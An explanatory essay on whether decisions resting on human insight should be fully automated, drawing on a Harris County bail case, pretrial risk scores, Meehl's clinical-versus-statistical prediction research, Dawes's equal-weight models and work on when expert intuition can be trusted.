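# Human judgement and algorithmic decision-making: accuracy, fairness, transparency and the case for keeping some decisions with people

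## The claim that decisions resting on human insight should not be fully automated

Institutions increasingly use algorithms to advise or replace the people who decide who gets bail, a job, a loan or a medical treatment. Researchers in law, psychology, economics and computer science compare human and algorithmic decisions on accuracy, fairness and transparency. One common position is that decisions which rest on human insight, experience and intuition are poor candidates for full automation. Whether that is right depends on what such a decision consists of, which an ordinary bail hearing can illustrate.

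### A bail hearing and its six parts

On 24 August 2016, officers in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, arrested a man for possessing less than two ounces of marijuana. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas's *Memorandum and Opinion Setting Out Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2017), a ruling on the county's bail system, describes his hearing and identifies him as D. M. That afternoon a hearing officer, who sets bail in the county, told D. M. that the bail on the charge sheet was too low for someone with five convictions for felonies and nine for misdemeanours, which are lesser crimes. D. M. said he had one felony. The officer spent most of the next four and a half minutes looking through the record and counting. Even when he included two felony charges that had ended as misdemeanour convictions, he did not reach five. He still set bail at $5,000 and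 refused a personal bond, which would have let D. M. leave on a promise to pay if he failed to appear. D. M. said that his fiancée was pregnant, that he earned the household's only income and that he had never missed a court date. The officer replied that he took all that into consideration, and pointed back to the convictions. D. M. pleaded guilty the next day and left jail.

Deciding whether to release D. M. required someone to gather the facts, combine them into a prediction of what he would do if released, notice anything relevant that the record omitted, weigh his liberty against the risk, give reasons, and answer for the result. A person can do each of these tasks, and software can do more of them than one might expect.

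Interviewers from Pretrial Services, the county agency that reports on defendants, gathered the facts. They typically spent 15 to 20 minutes asking about home, job and criminal history, then phoned references. A database query could have counted the convictions more reliably than the officer did, provided the entries were right. The officer could base the prediction on his own impression, but the agency also produced a score. It gave one point for each of 17 items, including a past failure to appear, being on parole, being male, being under 30 and not owning a car. Three points or fewer meant low risk, and eight or more meant high risk.

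None of the 17 items covers a pregnant fiancée. Unlike a form, a person can hear such a fact and ask whether it matters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe a system for allotting home care with a field for foot problems. The assessor entered none, because the patient was an amputee. But that failure comes from the fixed fields, and some newer software has no such fields and can take in a transcript of everything D. M. said. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tests models on bail decisions using case reports paired with photographs of the accused, which raises the separate question of whether a face should count.

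Weighing values is harder to automate completely. It involves questions such as how much risk justifies jailing an unconvicted man who cannot pay. The officer could weigh that in each case, and the county's judges had also answered it in advance by adopting a schedule that set bail from the charge and the criminal history. Software can apply the same weights to thousands of cases, but people chose those weights. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make the same point about the cut-off between "high" and "low" risk, which they call a normative rather than an empirical matter.

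D. M. was given the reason "based on all your priors". Hearing officers wrote no findings, only an occasional note such as "Safety". A points form at least shows which items produced the score. Accountability for the result is the part of a decision that software is least able to take over, since nobody can discipline a program or vote it out. But the accountable person need not make the decision. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) has drafters name an official who is responsible for the software's decisions.

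### Algorithms, advice and full automation

An algorithm is a procedure that turns recorded facts into a score, a recommendation or a decision. People can specify it in advance, or software can learn it from data. The bail schedule is a fixed rule that people wrote and can apply without a computer. A statistical model predicts an outcome from how often it occurred in similar past cases. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American risk score, uses nine factors. Their weights seem to come from a regression, and its makers rounded them to whole numbers. The Harris County form was cruder because it weighted every item equally. The U.S. District Court gave the example of a 29-year-old man with no criminal record, a part-time job, a flatmate, no car and no landline. He would score the same as an older woman on probation with several felony convictions, a missed court date, an outstanding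 warrant and a new charge of violence.

Statistical models can also reproduce human decisions instead of predicting outcomes, as when software grades essays the way teachers graded them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat this as a separate form of automation. These models must be trained on people's judgements, which are not needed to predict an outcome such as court attendance from attendance records.

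A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can read a case file and write a judgement with reasons. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones, the same appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case came from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experimenters varied whether the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant seemed repentant or contemptuous of the court. The defendant's attitude had no legal bearing. The judges discounted the precedent and leaned towards the sympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's attitude, much as law students had done. It also wrote brief opinions that Posner and Saran think any lawyer would find coherent. They do not conclude that it judged better.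 Legal philosophers have long disputed whether a good judge ever bends the law for a sympathetic party, and a single simulated case cannot settle the question.

Any of these algorithms can be given more or less control over the final decision. Algorithmic advice is a score or recommendation that a person sees before making the final decision. In full automation, no person judges the individual case before the decision takes effect. A decision can be fully automated even when people are involved. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and official guidance quoted by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* counts a decision as solely automated when someone routinely applies the computer's output without influencing the result. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out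 that people also choose the type of model, pick and label the data and keep the machines running. On his account, full automation lacks human judgement at one particular moment, after the algorithm has classified the person.

Discretion is the authority to choose among permitted outcomes according to the circumstances of the case. Texas law gave hearing officers this authority and listed considerations for them, including the defendant's ability to pay. Yet they kept to the scheduled bail amount in 88.9 per cent of misdemeanour cases, so a fixed rule mostly determined the amount even though a person presided. The county later went further, this time in defendants' favour. Under a court rule that came out of the lawsuit's settlement, most people arrested for misdemeanours are released promptly without a hearing or any individual judgement of their case, as the ODonnell Monitor (2021) reported.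 Anyone who objects to full automation on principle has to say whether they also object to this rule, or only to automating decisions that go against someone.

### The argument and its four readings

When California considered replacing money bail with a risk score, the judge Quentin Kopp, whom Huq quotes, warned that technology "cannot replace the depth of judicial knowledge, experience, and expertise" in the courtroom. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, give a fuller version. Decisions about people, they argue, call for qualitative, emotional and moral judgement, which algorithms cannot now supply and perhaps never will. Australian drafting guidance likewise treats the risk of automation as rising with the human cognition a decision requires. In steps, the argument is:

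1. Some decisions rely on the insight, experience and intuition of the person who makes them.
2. Nobody can write these qualities down or have software learn them from data; or else they lose their worth when a machine stands in for the person.
3. So institutions should not fully automate such decisions.

The two halves of step 2 are different claims, and the first does not establish the conclusion on its own. Even if nobody can write down how an experienced hearing officer assesses a defendant, a model that predicts court attendance does not have to copy the officer, only to be right at least as often. The first half therefore needs a further premise, that no other method does the job as well, and whether that is true is a factual question. The second half does not need this premise, but no finding about accuracy could support that half either.

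Step 1 also needs checking, because a decision may feel like insight to the person making it and still follow a simple pattern. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 later bail rulings by 21 Harris County magistrates, in cases that still went to a hearing. They fitted each magistrate with small decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about factors such as age and earlier warrants. Leaving aside rulings that no good tree could match, the trees reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions of 17 magistrates. But the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all the cases, so a rule of refusing everyone would already match about that share. The rulings that fitted no tree, between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's cases, are more informative. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them,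 and every one was explained by a clerical error, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned and the data lacked. Some of these rulings therefore drew on human knowledge, but the study did not measure what the defendants went on to do, so it is unknown whether that knowledge led to better rulings.

People who accept the argument may mean any of four things. On the prediction reading, an experienced person forecasts better than a formula given the same facts. To test this, researchers need to give both the same information about cases with known outcomes and count their errors. The evidence generally contradicts the prediction claim, as Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) note in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, though people often still prefer a human to decide.

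That defeat does not rule out the information reading, which holds that the person knows more about the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the algorithm's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). U is the facts that only the judge has, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is cues that carry little or no information, such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, and that produce noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgements of similar cases. The judge predicts better than the algorithm only if U improves accuracy by more than ε and inconsistent reasoning reduce it. An experiment that gives a person and an algorithm the same typed summary cannot test this, because it leaves out U. The test needs real decision-makers who have the whole case in front of them. D. M. supplied several facts of the kind U represents, but they made no difference.

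The claim can also mean that people give better reasons for their decisions. Testing this requires evidence on whether the stated reasons really drove the decision and whether the person affected can use them to contest it. A highly accurate model could fail both tests. As Axios reported in *Can judging be automated?* (2018), the law professor Eugene Volokh would accept a computer judge if a panel of people rated its opinions at least as good as a human judge's. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that precisely because chatbots can simulate reasoning, many decisions should still require a human reasoner who responds to the affected person's arguments. This objection does not depend on the machine's reasons being worse.

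The claim is now read as one about entitlement, meaning that a person should decide regardless of accuracy. A Jotwell review of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* gives one version, that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. Software never stands trial, so even a perfect predictor would fail this test. Only moral argument can establish the entitlement reading, but accuracy still matters because, if the software makes fewer mistakes than a person, insisting on a person means that more people suffer wrong decisions.

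Solove and Matsumi draw on more than one of these readings. They object that numbers leave out the qualitative detail of a person's life, which belongs to the information reading, and a better record could partly meet that objection. They also object that algorithms do not feel, which a better record would not answer.

### Actual deciders and three empirical questions

All four readings compare a person with a machine, and it is easy to make that comparison unfair by imagining one of them at its best. *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), in The Regulatory Review, concludes from Huq's work that any right to a human decision must rest on a comparison, and notes that officials give no reasons for many of their acts, from street stops to the Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case. Harris County's hearing officers testified that they weighed every factor the law lists, but the U.S. District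 Court watched many hours of recordings and gave little or no credit to their claims of careful case-by-case consideration. Hearings typically took one or two minutes, and defendants almost never had a lawyer. In one recording the plaintiffs selected, an officer raised bail from $5,000 to $25,000 because the defendant had answered "yeah" instead of "yes". The chief hearing officer testified that she did not and could not track how often the people she released failed to appear, so she had little chance to learn from her mistakes.

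The failings of human decision-makers don't make the algorithm good. Solove and Matsumi call the inference that machines must be better because people are bad the "Awful Human Argument", and they reject it. The algorithm actually in use deserves the same scrutiny as the people, since a real form scored the man with no record like the woman with several felonies. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that lone individuals are the wrong benchmark, because institutions have procedures for checking and challenging such decisions. A fair comparison is between whole arrangements, including any appeal and how well it works. It could also include an improved human hearing, with a lawyer and more than two minutes, though anyone who proposes this should count the cost and show that somebody will pay it.

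Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three empirical questions about accuracy: whether the algorithm predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than people do, and whether it improves their decisions when they get it as advice. A yes to one does not establish a yes to the next. For six American pretrial risk scores, a review they cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale that gives the chance of ranking a random person who goes on to have the bad outcome above a random person who does not, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The tools therefore predict moderately well, but these values do not show whether a judge would have done better. Even a score that beats judges will achieve little if they ignore it. In 2015, Harris County's hearing officers refused a personal bond in 66.3 per cent of the cases where Pretrial Services had recommended one.

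For full automation, the comparison between the algorithm and people matters most, because no one is left to take the algorithm's advice. Trials that test algorithms as advisers are an unreliable guide to how they would perform alone. Advice can fail because judges ignore a good score, even where automation might have succeeded. It can also work because judges catch a poor score's mistakes, which automation would have let through.

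## Why a formula usually predicts better than an expert given the same facts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl showed how researchers could settle the dispute between experts and formulas by counting. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) grew out of lectures from 1947, when many of his colleagues doubted that anyone could infer one person's future from figures about a group. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who made this objection in 1942. Even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. He will either reoffend or go straight, for causes in his own life. Ten years later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave the standard reply, and Meehl's view ended up closer to Hill's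 than to Allport's. Hill argued that doctors who reject statistics because every patient is unique undermine their own practice, since they choose treatments by what they saw happen to earlier patients.

### Meehl's question and its conditions

Meehl asked whether a statistical model predicts more accurately than a specialist who weighs the facts informally. He called the specialist's method "clinical", a term he applied to parole and law school admissions as well as medicine.

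Meehl set conditions on the comparison. The question must have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. The facts must be in a form that a machine can read, although people may have supplied them, for instance by rating a patient's facial expression. The expert and the statistical model must work from the same facts. They must be judged by their average performance over many cases, so that one brilliant guess counts for no more than any other correct one. Under those conditions, Meehl concluded, the model would never do worse than the expert. He still thought experts indispensable for open-ended questions.

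### The evidence since 1928

The earliest comparison Meehl found came from Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored parolees on 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, giving one point for each favourable factor. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Prison psychiatrists had also judged the men, and Recht gives figures for two of them. One was right about 85 per cent of the men he expected to keep to their parole and 30 per cent of those he expected to violate it. For the other, the figures were 80 and 51 per cent. For Burgess's count, with a cutoff of ten points, they were 86 and 51 per cent, so it did about as well on each kind of prediction as whichever psychiatrist was better at it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective,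 Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, give a slightly different account. They count three psychiatrists and 3,000 parolees, correcting the figure of 1,000 in Meehl's book. They report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and that they left a sizeable share of the men undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

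Later studies often gave the people more information than the formula. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview with the student. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

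A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia shows more clearly where people go wrong. The psychiatrists could observe patients usefully but combined their observations badly. The formula used the same kind of impressions that the psychiatrists formed. Its 30 items included loose judgements, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character, and its author set the weights by hand from earlier research. The formula correctly identified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52 per cent. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 per cent. Grove and Meehl suspect that knowledge of the staff's forecasts influenced the later assessment of outcomes, which would have made the staff look more accurate than they were.

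By 1954 about 20 studies had compared statistical prediction with informal judgement, and Grove and Meehl say that the statistical method did at least as well in all of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest count, covering 136 studies of health and behaviour, including diagnosis, parole and job success. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl, summarising the same studies, counted a formula as clearly better if, for example, it was right in 60 per cent of cases and people were right in 50. By that standard, formulas were clearly better in 64 studies, people were clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64.

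This often-repeated split is the one most favourable to formulas. Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues found that the formula clearly won in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and people clearly won in 6 to 16 per cent. But people had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and in none did they have less. The judges' experience and training made little or no difference. People did relatively worse when the facts included an interview, which counts against the view that human judgement is most useful when meeting someone face to face. The eight studies that people won had nothing obvious in common, so they do not point to a field in which experts reliably predict better.

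In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and fellow counselling psychologists pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis and got similar results. Recht reports that the statistical method did better on 52 per cent of the 48 predictions, the clinician did better on 10 per cent, and the two performed comparably on 38 per cent.

The best evidence on jobs and college places comes from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013), which pooled 17 studies in which assessors rated applicants and a formula scored them. Both the ratings and the scores were correlated with how the applicants later performed, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For job performance, the correlation was .44 for the formulas and .28 for the assessors. For performance in job training it was .31 and .16, and for college grades .58 and .48. The formulas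 predicted better even though the assessors knew the jobs and organisations, and many had information that the formula lacked.

The gap varied. For academic outcomes other than grades, such as finishing a degree, formulas and people predicted almost equally well (.47 and .46), and in one small study the faculty's ratings of 38 students predicted better than the formula (.74 against .54). The figures also depend on an organisation having enough data to set its weights well. When Kuncel and colleagues estimated how weights fitted to one batch of applicants would perform on the next, the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes they studied, though the assessors still did no better than the formula.

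None of these correlations is high. When the psychologist Robyn Dawes recommended a formula for graduate admissions, a dean objected that its correlation with later success was only .4, compared with .2 for the committee's judgement, and that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that squaring those figures gives the share of the variation each one accounts for, which is 16 per cent for the formula and 4 per cent for the committee, and asked why anyone supposed the remaining 84 per cent was predictable. The dean still had a point, because a formula can predict better than every available expert and still be a poor basis for a decision about someone's life.

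### Why averages reward the group's rate

Recht thinks these results should surprise nobody, and he derives the reason from standard decision theory. Each person *i* has recorded facts xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if not. A forecaster gives each person a numerical forecast pᵢ. The testers choose in advance a scoring rule S(p, y) that turns each forecast and outcome into a penalty. The forecaster's result is the average penalty over all N people.

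Under Meehl's conditions a forecast may depend only on the recorded facts, so two people with identical facts must get the same forecast. Now sort people into groups with identical facts. Write nₓ for the number of people in the group with facts x, and qₓ for the share of that group who have the bad outcome. Everyone in the group gets the same forecast pₓ, so a share qₓ of them incur the penalty S(pₓ, 1) and the rest incur S(pₓ, 0). The average penalty is then

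S_avg = Σₓ (nₓ / N) × [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)]

Each group has its own bracket, which the forecaster can minimise without affecting the others. Nothing inside a bracket refers to an individual, so under any scoring rule, the best forecast for a group depends only on that rule and the group's outcome rate qₓ.

A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (p − y)². Under this rule, the bracket becomes q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects how mixed the group's outcomes are, and no forecast based on the same facts can reduce it. The second is zero when the forecast equals the group's rate, so that rate is the best forecast.

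Suppose 30 of 100 parolees with the same record will fail, and a formula forecasts a 0.3 chance of failure for everyone. The squared error is 0.7², or 0.49, for each of the 30 failures and 0.3², or 0.09, for each of the 70 successes. The total is 21, an average of 0.21 per parolee.

Suppose an expert sees the same records, forecasts 0.6 for half the men and 0 for the others, and sorts them no better than chance, so that 15 men fail in each half. In the half with a forecast of 0.6, each failure adds 0.16 and each success 0.36, for a total of 15. In the other half, each of the 15 failures adds 1 and the successes add nothing, so the total is again 15. The average across all 100 men is 0.30. The forecasts average 0.3, so the expert is neither too harsh nor too lenient overall, and the extra 0.09 comes entirely from noise. Every forecast is 0.3 away from the group's rate of 0.3, so the variance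 of the forecasts is 0.3², or 0.09. In general, random scatter around the group's rate raises the Brier score by exactly the variance of the forecasts.

The same holds when predictions are counted as right or wrong. If 70 of 100 men succeed, someone who predicts that all of them will succeed is right 70 times. Someone who knows that 30 will fail, and picks 30 men at random as the failures, is right about 58 times.

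The expert's variation could improve accuracy if it reflected real differences between the men. To beat 0.21 with forecasts of 0.6 and 0, the expert would have to place at least 23 of the 30 failures in the suspect half, compared with the 15 expected by chance. But these men's records are identical, so the expert would need facts from outside the record, which Meehl's conditions exclude.

Recht's claim that statistics therefore wins almost by definition is a little too strong. The algebra identifies the best forecast for someone who already knows the outcome rates. A real formula has to estimate them from past cases, and the algebra doesn't rule out an expert estimating them just as well. Small errors matter little, since a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the score. The harder problem is that too few people share exactly the same record. Burgess's 21 factors, each scored 0 or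 1, allow about two million different records, and he had 3,000 men. A formula for real cases therefore cannot look up the rate for each record and has to simplify, usually by adding the factors together. Only experiments can establish whether a formula simplified in this way still beats people.

### How a copy of an expert can beat the expert

If noise makes experts less accurate, removing only the noise should improve their predictions. Goldberg (1970) tested this in *Man Versus Model of Man*, using data that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. They based their ratings on each patient's profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire.

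For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression, a weighted sum of the 11 scores that matched that psychologist's own ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit it. He then checked the psychologists and their models against the diagnoses, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When he fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

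The advantage was small, an average correlation of .31 against .28, and Goldberg's equation for it is more interesting than its size:

accuracy of the psychologist = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. G measures how closely the psychologist's weights match the best ones, and Rₛ measures how consistently the psychologist applies their own weights from one patient to the next. C measures valid insight that a weighted sum misses, such as recognising that a particular combination of scores matters. The model applies the psychologist's weights with perfect consistency and uses nothing else, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ.

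On average, G was .68 and Rₑ was .46, and multiplying them gives the model's accuracy of .31. Multiplying that by the average Rₛ of .77 lowers the psychologist's accuracy to .24, and the term containing C adds back nearly .05. So these psychologists did notice something real in the profiles that a simple sum could not capture, but they lost more accuracy by departing from their own policy than they gained from what they noticed. There was an exception when Goldberg split the patients by hospital or clinic. In one of the seven groups, the typical psychologist clearly beat the model, by .20 to .13.

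Averaging the judgements of several people also removes noise. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated .35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model of a single psychologist. A model of that average did slightly worse than the average itself. But few hospitals could have 29 psychologists read every file. A regression fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached .46, compared with .39 for the best single psychologist.

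Later work supports Goldberg's finding. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann pooled studies of this kind and found that models of experts appear even more accurate after a correction for measurement error. But if the experts share a mistaken belief about which facts matter, a model of their judgements applies that belief every time, whereas the experts might occasionally have departed from it and spared someone harm. Software that learns from past human decisions has the same problem, which does not arise in the same form when a formula learns from outcomes.

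### Why equal weights do well

Goldberg's result left open whether the experts' particular weights mattered or whether almost any consistent rule would have predicted as well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reports a test he devised with Bernard Corrigan. They kept the same predictors, gave each weight the correct sign, and drew its size at random, 10,000 times for each dataset. They also tried weighting every predictor equally. The table shows correlations with the actual outcome.

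| Prediction | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

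Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights did better than either. The row on faculty ratings is the most striking, but it warrants some caution because Dawes had usable committee judgements for only 23 of the 111 students.

Equal weights work because different sensible weightings of the same facts usually produce similar predictions. If two predictors X and Y are uncorrelated, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate .80. Adding several weak predictors together also lets their separate errors partly cancel. Dawes gives a formula for the accuracy of an equally weighted sum. If M predictors each correlate r with the outcome, and correlate c with one another on average, their sum correlates M × r / √(M + M(M − 1)c) with the outcome. Four predictors with r = .3 and c = .2 give about .47, compared with .3 for any one of them alone.

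Regression can do better than equal weights only with enough data to find better weights. Dawes says this takes 15 or 20 cases for each predictor. The psychiatric data had 78 patients for each score, and regression did much better. The data on graduate grades had nine students for each predictor, and equal weights did slightly better. Across the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl summarised, weighted formulas did best and plain sums of raw scores less well. This is consistent with Dawes, who insists on putting the predictors on a common scale before adding them.

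Some of the formulas are very simple. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, repeats the finding that 28 out of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. Dawes adds that all 12 unhappy couples in the same data argued more often than they had sex. In a study of bankruptcy, 43 loan officers each tried to pick out the 30 firms in a list of 60 that would fail within three years. On average, they classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities gave the right answer for 80 per cent, and only nine of the officers did better.

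Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing which facts to consider, and at knowing whether each makes an outcome more or less likely, but bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died, specialists examined biopsies, recorded several features and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings were useless for predicting how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict it when combined by a regression. Combining facts is hard partly because they come in different units. An admissions tutor who compares a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with a score of 680 and an average of 3.7 needs to know how widely each measure varies among applicants and how well it predicts success, and Dawes says that few do.

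Items therefore still need to be chosen carefully when they are weighted equally. A form like Harris County's might still rank defendants tolerably on average, but that would not help someone with a clean record who got the same score as a repeat offender.

### Averages, stale formulas and open questions

Recht accepts the evidence but objects to the conclusions people draw from it. He calls the contest "rigged" because scoring forecasts by their average performance already settles which method is best. He calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure determines the choice of action. Meehl anticipated this objection. A clinician may notice that a case is different, as when a man who goes to the cinema every Friday has just broken his leg. But someone can count how often the clinician is right about such exceptions, and Meehl thought a clinician who was wrong too often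 was best ignored.

Meehl's argument is stronger than Recht's on forecasting. An expert who claims to see exceptions is claiming to be right about them more often than not. That is a claim about the expert's track record, which is an average. A parole board or a bank also decides thousands of cases and has good reason to care how many it gets wrong. Recht's objection is stronger when he points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits that a statistical evaluation leaves out. If a judge releases a man partly so that he can be present when his child is born, a score based on court attendance does not include that benefit.

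Counting errors still requires deciding which errors matter. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared diagnostic formulas with doctors' judgement and concluded that the differences probably came from different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A lower threshold means fewer missed illnesses but more false alarms, so the better threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. Recht's derivation can account for this because the scoring rule may penalise one error more than another, but people have to set the penalties.

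Formulas also go out of date. The derivation assumes that the people a formula is applied to resemble those in the data used to build it. If the failure rate among the 100 parolees rose from 30 to 40 per cent, a formula still forecasting 0.3 would score only 0.01 worse than an updated one. If the rate rose to 60 per cent, the old formula would score 0.09 worse, which is as much as the noisy expert lost through random guessing. Software engineers call this staleness, and technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to prevent it. Recht says medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades, although they become ineffective within a few years.

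Kuncel and colleagues are less worried, at least about hiring. They argue that the qualities that make a good manager have changed little since the 1950s, and that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless a predictor that used to count in someone's favour starts to count against them. They know of no case where that happened. If it did, they would have an expert choose new weights and let the formula apply them. Their argument is about ranking people, and a formula can still rank people well while its forecasts drift far from actual outcomes. This drift may not harm an employer who wants the best ten of a hundred applicants, but it matters a good deal to a court that jails everyone above a fixed level of risk. Both have to keep recording outcomes to notice it.

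The test covers only questions with a short list of possible answers. Researchers can later check a parole board's prediction of whether a man will reoffend, but they cannot score its view of what would help him stay out of prison in the same way, because nobody can list all the possible answers beforehand. The condition that facts be machine-readable rules out much less than it did in 1954, when computers could barely recognise printed letters. Recht notes that language models can now process patients' health records, which gives formulas and software more facts to predict from. Meehl's evidence still does not cover a language model that drafts a treatment plan or a parolee's programme of support, because the experts and formulas in those 70 years of studies were making forecasts that someone could check.

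## When expert intuition can be trusted and when it adds information

Most of the experts in Meehl's evidence were predicting slow and uncertain outcomes, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. Other researchers began with people whose quick judgements seem to work. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied firefighting commanders, who often have to act before they can list their options. The researchers expected each commander to compare two options at most, but the commanders usually thought of only one.

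A commander would recognise the type of fire, think of a suitable action, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. If the plan had a flaw, the commander adjusted it, and moved on to the next most plausible plan only if no adjustment would work. Over more than ten years of fighting fires and imagining others, these commanders had learned how flames spread and what a house looks like shortly before it collapses.

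Expert intuition is a judgement that an experienced person reaches quickly without being able to state all the steps. It draws on tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters, gave the general account of this skill: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." He and William Chase estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight.

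The firefighting research explains how commanders decide, but it does not show that a formula would decide worse. Klein and others in his field mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues, whereas Meehl counted errors. An experienced clinician can predict better than a novice but worse than a weighted sum.

### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement, expected to disagree with Klein about expert intuition. They worked on the question together for several years and subtitled the resulting article "A Failure to Disagree". Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that regularly go with the outcome, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice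 with prompt, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit meets both conditions when judging whether a baby has an infection. Early signs exist, even if the nurse cannot name them, and blood tests soon show whether the nurse was right. Someone who picks shares does not meet them, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. That leaves nothing regular to learn, however long the person practises. Long-range political forecasting seems just as hopeless, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. People can still learn from regular cues when the outcome is uncertain, as a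 good poker player does in learning which bets are worth making despite losing many hands.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if the feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if it misleads. One of his examples of a wicked environment is the hospital ward of an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them, and their illness then seemed to confirm his intuition.

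Bail has a milder form of the same problem. A judge can find out what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this selective labels. A judge who jails a harmless person therefore gets no sign of the mistake. Harris County's chief hearing officer also could not track the people she had released.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed which occupations show real expertise. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts did well. Court judges, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and personnel selectors did badly, and they make many of the decisions that institutions now consider automating. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at only some of their tasks. An auditor may be expert at checking what customers owe a firm but much worse at spotting fraud. So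 it makes little sense to ask whether a whole profession has trustworthy intuition.

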